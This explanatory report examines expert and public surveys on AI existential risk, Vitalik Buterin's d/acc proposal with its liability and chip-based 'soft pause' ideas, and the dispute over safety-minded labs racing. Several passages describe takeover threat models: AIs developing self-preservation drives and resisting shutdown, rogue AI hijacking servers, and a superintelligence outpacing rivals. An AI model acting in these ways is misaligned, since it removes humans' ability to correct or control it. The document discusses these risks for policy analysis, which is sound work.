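Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%. A few high estimates can produce such a gap. If nine people answer 5% and a tenth answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is

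(9 × 5% + 95%) / 10 = 14%.

A journalist could accurately report either figure as what the average researcher thinks, but one makes researchers sound three times as worried as the other. Readers couldn't tell from either figure how widely the answers varied.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. In a different group, asked only about such catastrophes resulting from people's inability to control AI, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, even though one route cannot be more probable than all routes together. Chance may explain some of this small difference, but not the gap in forecasts of when machines will outdo people. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2047 when asked about all tasks, and by 2116 when asked about all occupations, although an occupation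 is little more than a set of tasks.

Members of the public may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

Survey results can depend more on who answers than on what the questions are. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The team found no sign that this had greatly distorted the results, and only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists probably did not dominate the sample. But the audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the extinction question. People who choose to attend such an event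 are likely to be more worried than most.

Organisers can also create two camps by the way they recruit. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists because they disagreed. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. This method is useful for studying a disagreement, but it doesn't show how many people stand between the two groups.

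### Tool or agent?

The best evidence that the two-camp picture is partly right comes from a smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field wanted to explain why experts' estimates differ so much, at a time when online debate was turning "tribal". Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They were mostly academics, with smaller numbers from industry and AI safety. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work.

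Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of answers that tended to go together. The first, in which AI is a controllable tool, combines the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overblown. The second, in which AI is an uncontrollable agent, combines the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

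These beliefs were also correlated with views on whether and how soon to build artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who wanted to build it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it.

These are clusters of beliefs rather than people, though, and many people hold beliefs from both. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and respondents from industry were the least likely to think so.

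Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the warnings. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the general principle behind the worry that an AI would resist being switched off, or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity went with roughly 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the term well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

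Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but worry may also lead people to read more about safety. The sample also included people from a safety fellowship, who know the vocabulary and are worried. Including them would produce a correlation between familiarity and worry even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

To test whether reading changes opinions, Field randomly assigned each survey respondent a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were small enough to be due to chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result gives little reason to expect better explanations to end the dispute quickly. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning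 concepts, so each side can accuse the other of lacking expertise.

The survey had only 111 respondents, about ten of them safety researchers, so it cannot show how many experts hold either outlook. It makes it plausible that many disagreements about AI risk start from different ideas of what AI is. That would help explain why two camps seem so easy to recognise in debates even though most researchers' forecasts are mixed.

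### What Americans mean by "too fast"

The public is much less divided about the speed of AI development than experts were in 2023. In a poll of 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% considered the pace about right.

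Other polls had similar results. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 63% chose "too quickly", 2% chose "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that only 1% thought AI was moving too slowly. The polls differ on the size of the party gap. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, while YouGov's figures were 71% and 66%. All these polls covered only the United States.

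In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. These respondents did not necessarily disapprove of the pace, and some may have been pleased with it.

Public concern about AI grew around the time the two camps formed and has hardly changed since. In November 2021, 37% of US adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That share had risen to 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). Much of the concern is about work, since 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

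People who answered "too fast" may want a slightly slower pace or a ban, and the pollsters did not ask them to choose between the two, so these results don't show that most Americans want AI development to stop. About eight in ten of the same AP-NORC respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half rated promoting technological innovation as highly, which is compatible with thinking that companies are releasing AI too quickly.

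### Using AI and wanting it regulated

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She told Ortutay and Sanders that President Trump's opposition to regulating AI frustrated her and that she worried about its effects on children.

Her combination of views is common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, which divided them by how often they had used AI in the past month. The government had done too little to regulate AI in the opinion of 63% of heavy users, 70% of light users and 71% of people who had not used it at all. Heavy users made up about 34% of adults and light users about 45%, so the share of all adults who both used AI and wanted more regulation was roughly

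0.34 × 0.63 + 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53.

People who used AI were much more hopeful about its effects than people who didn't, but only slightly less supportive of regulation. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 29% expected a negative one. Among non-users, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one.

Among all adults in the Annenberg survey, 18% expected a positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring. Annenberg asked about ten years instead of twenty, and 35% of its respondents said good and bad effects would be equal. The difference between the surveys is a reason not to treat either number as the share of Americans who are optimists.

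Opinions also depended on which effect people had in mind. In an earlier round that began in February, 57% expected AI to help medical research, while in the summer 69% expected it to harm privacy and data security. Asking for more regulation also doesn't settle what the rules should do. A limit on training larger models would affect the pace of research, while a law protecting children's data might not.

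## Does d/acc offer a third way?

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc is a proposal to speed up technologies that defend people and spread power. It is the best-known attempt to reject the choice between stopping AI and building it as fast as possible. Much of it would be useful whatever happens with AI. It is less clear whether d/acc deals with what doomers fear most, that somebody will build a superintelligence before the defences are ready. Buterin added to the proposal in 2025 because of that problem.

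### From techno-optimism to defence

Buterin (2023) proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, published on November 27, 2023, six weeks after Marc Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. Life expectancy has risen so much over the past century that both world wars look like mere dips on a chart of it. But Buterin thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. One of his examples is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

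Buterin generally favors faster technological progress, but he makes an exception for AI. He thinks it may become a new kind of mind that replaces humans as the dominant species, so he does not see it as "just another technology". He warns that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, and he worries about a friendly one too. When he asked people to name an appealing future with superintelligence, most chose the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where machines called Minds run everything. Buterin sees the humans in those novels as little more than pets. He also fears that AI would let a few hundred people, or even five, watch and control a whole country.

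Buterin also distrusts the many AI safety plans that put a small group in charge. His example is OpenAI's board, which he calls undemocratic and unaccountable. He has a similar doubt about e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for military technology, because they seem to him to assume that America will always be on the right side.

So he looks for protection that works no matter who is in charge. The "d" in d/acc stands for several words. *Defensive* technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them. *Decentralized* and *democratic* mean that this protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. *Differential* means choosing which technologies to speed up.

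Buterin uses Switzerland to connect defence with decentralised, democratic government. Its cantons hold much of the power and its voters settle major questions by referendum, and he argues that such a loosely governed country survived partly because mountains made it hard to invade. He sees the opposite kind of government on the open steppes of Eurasia, where attack was easy. Technology could offer protection as the mountains did. Faster vaccines, for instance, leave less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. Switzerland is a favourable example, though. Mountains have also sheltered warlords, so easy defence may help free government but isn't enough to produce it.

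Buterin credits the core of d/acc to differential technology development, an idea from the effective altruism literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of it in 2002, and researchers at Oxford set it out more fully in 2022. Its main point is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. A vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus appears will save people who would die if it arrived five years later. The principle is therefore to hold back dangerous technologies as well as advance protective ones. Buterin endorsed both in 2023 but wrote almost entirely about advancing protective technologies.

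He divides defence into four fields:

- **Physical:** infrastructure that survives a disaster or a war, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online.
- **Biological:** protection against disease, such as filtering the air in buildings.
- **Cyber:** protection against attackers whom everyone can recognise as attackers. One example is a cryptographic proof that lets people show they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
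- **Information:** help where people disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

A story in his follow-up essay shows how such defences would add up. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a new virus in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when that happens and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out. Suppose that these people infect nobody and that each case would otherwise lead to *R* others. Each case then leads to

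*R* × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4*R*

new ones, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which means that *R* must be below 2.5. The filters would have to bring *R* down that far first. If they did, nobody would need to force the other 40% to do anything.

### Superintelligence

Defenses such as clean air would not stop a superintelligence, and Buterin considers two common plans for dealing with one before offering his own. One plan is a single international project to build it. He thinks this would become a minimal world government, and that people do not trust any institution enough to let it run one.

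His evidence is nine small polls covering three online platforms and three possible monopolists. Respondents chose between having one body control highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start and having everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

Most respondents were Buterin's followers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that they tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. If many of the same people voted in several of the polls, the nine results are not independent evidence. The polls also offered no option for anyone who wanted neither a monopoly nor a delay, as most accelerationists would. They suggest that this audience strongly dislikes an AI monopoly, but they cannot show how many people want AI delayed.

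The other plan, which many in e/acc favour, is to have many AIs keep one another in check. Buterin has tried to maintain that kind of balance at Ethereum, where the community did not want any one program to run most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be less stable, since the strongest might improve itself so far beyond the others that nobody could restore the balance. Nielsen shares this doubt, because information markets often have one winner. Even if the balance lasted, the AIs might keep humans as pets.

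Buterin therefore favours merging human and machine thinking. The early stages involve ordinary tools, such as image editors in which a person and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come later and cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers. He argues that developers have less reason to leave the planning to the AI if a person takes part in every step.

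Buterin expects societies that insist on human control to lose out to societies that let machines decide. But the same competition would work against merged minds if the human part were the slower one. Nielsen doubts that competition always works this way, since computers have long beaten people at chess and people still run the game. But he is more pessimistic than Buterin about who would control the merger. Technology gives power to those who make it, even with open-source software, because very few people have the skill and time to change it.

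### Slowing down the dangerous part

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in the AI safety community. They argued that fifty years might be enough to build all these defences, but that artificial general intelligence could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, someone would also have to slow the dangerous work, because building defences does not stop anyone from doing it. In January 2025, Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little more than vague appeals on this point, and he proposed two measures.

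The first is legal liability, which makes people pay for the harm their AI does. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI is used for, and then the companies that build and offer it, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment share the liability, which would give companies a reason to secure their servers before a rogue AI could take them over.

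Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. For example, a failed California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. But liability would do little to prevent the worst outcomes, since no company could pay the damages and nobody could sue after an extinction. Buterin himself says that liability doesn't cover armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause such a disaster.

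If liability proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. That is a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100. Since

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6,

it would undo roughly three to seven doublings of the supply. In the most developed version, new industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week. Major international bodies would issue them, and at least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Laptops and phones would be outside the scheme.

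This goes much further than anything in the first essay, and it fits poorly with the word "decentralized" because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's large AI systems by withholding its signature. Buterin can answer that a power to stop everyone equally is safer than a monopoly, because the body that holds it cannot use AI against anyone. The scheme would still need the main chip-making countries to cooperate, and machines built before it began would lack the chip. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he thinks what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

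### Other objections and replies

The ozone layer and city smog are encouraging examples, but in both cases people had years to notice the damage and repair it. If the first mistake with superintelligence is fatal, there will be no chance to repair it. Buterin's reply is to build the defences in advance, which answers the objection only for attacks that people can foresee. He lists ways an AI might take over the world and matches each to a field of defence: cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and information defence against mass persuasion.

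Nielsen raises the harder case of "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilization and would be easy to make if anyone knew how. If they exist, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc has no plan for that. According to cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, Buterin has answered this kind of worry by calling for defensive technology that keeps up with offence and is open to everyone. That restates d/acc's aim but doesn't answer Nielsen's question of what to do if defence cannot keep up.

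Many technologies also serve both attack and defence. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and Nielsen notes that a government could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin replies that ideas such as "freedom" also have unclear boundaries but remain useful. His reply works for air filters, which are hard to misuse, but is less convincing for AI itself, since a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

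It is also unclear who would pay for the safety technology that d/acc calls for. In 2023 Buterin hoped that d/acc would change the culture of technology by giving developers something good to build. He thought the safety movement told them to stop and e/acc told them they were already heroes. Nielsen was not sure that appealing to people's values would be enough, because safety benefits everyone and so earns its makers too little. The companies that made Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

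Liability is part of Buterin's answer, and new ways of funding shared goods are the rest. He has long promoted quadratic funding, which tops up donations to a project so that, if the matching fund is large enough, the total is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

where each *c* is one person's donation. A hundred people giving $1 each would bring a project $10,000, while one person giving $100 would bring it only $100. The number of supporters therefore counts for more than their wealth. Buterin admits that it often becomes a popularity contest and neglects useful work that few people see, and he has since designed another scheme to correct this. None of these schemes has yet moved money on the scale of the AI industry's own spending.

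Accelerationists object to steering technology at all. Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc as Beff Jezos, debated Buterin on the a16z crypto podcast, run by Andreessen's firm, in an episode titled *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than any regulation or design can concentrate it. DeepSeek's cheap model is some evidence for this. Buterin thinks that markets often produce a single winner unless people intervene, and Prysm's dominance is evidence for his view. Either man could be right about AI today and wrong about superintelligence.

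### Buterin against the "good" labs

In November 2026 Buterin applied the same distrust of concentrated power to a plan from the cautious side. Some people argue that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and warn the public, a policy known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Scott Alexander opposed it, partly to keep open what he called "plan C", in which companies that care about safety build a lead, pause among themselves when AI becomes really dangerous, and use the time gained to make it safe.

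Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that plan C amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race to dominate AI, though its tone is wiser. In both, people who are sure of their own goodness speed up to arrive before everyone else. He uses one of Alexander's old essays against the plan. The essay favoured weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, over weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and Buterin puts racing in the second group. As EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises the argument, if several laboratories followed plan C, each could see the others as the danger.

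Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause to racing. In the passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to pause, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, so much of the dispute is about what to do if cooperation fails.

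According to EconoTimes, Buterin's alternative combines public access to AI models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Public access would weaken the leading companies' hold on the technology and help defenders. But it would also help attackers, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so the "decentralized" and "defensive" parts of d/acc can conflict.

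### "Normal technology" and "bloomers"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a different third way. It rejects the assumption, common to most doomers and accelerationists, that AI is on its way to becoming a superintelligence beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect society to take decades to absorb it. In his latest essay, Buterin stresses how quickly AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. That is strong evidence of what AI can do, but weaker evidence of how fast hospitals and governments will change the way they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable depends on.

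They disagree with Buterin about what AI is but support some of the same policies. Like him, they want society to become more resilient and worry about plans that concentrate control of AI. This overlap supports Buterin's 2023 claim that d/acc would make sense even if fears about AI turned out to be mostly unfounded.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI, accepts more of the accelerationists' optimism. In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, he divides people into four groups: doomers; "gloomers", who worry about nearer harms such as lost jobs; "zoomers", who want full speed; and "bloomers" like himself. Bloomers want companies to release AI gradually to many people and correct it as problems appear, so Hoffman sees progress and caution as compatible. His method depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, so the objection about a fatal first mistake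 applies to it even more directly than to d/acc.

### Is the middle right?

All three positions can benefit from the common mistake of assuming that the truth must lie between two extremes. If one engineer says a bridge can carry ten tonnes and another says thirty, their disagreement is no reason to drive a twenty-tonne lorry across it. Similarly, showing that "stop" and "go faster" aren't the only options doesn't show that any particular alternative is good.

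Buterin's argument does not depend on this mistake. He relies on claims that people can examine one by one, for example that inventors can shift the balance towards defence, and that concentrated power is dangerous even when the people who hold it mean well. D/acc is also not halfway between the camps on speed. Buterin wants some medicines approved faster than regulators allow, but his soft pause would be far more drastic than the six-month halt in training that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

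The way he promotes d/acc is more open to the charge. In the first essay, he tells supporters of e/acc that d/acc is a "subspecies" of their philosophy, and effective altruists that it is a new name for one of their own ideas. The essay's admirers included the host of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. But a proposal can please many people because each likes a different part of it. Buterin complained in 2025 that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". A supporter of e/acc may welcome faster vaccines and reject the chip that could switch off a data centre, although d/acc's answer to short timelines depends on measures like that chip.
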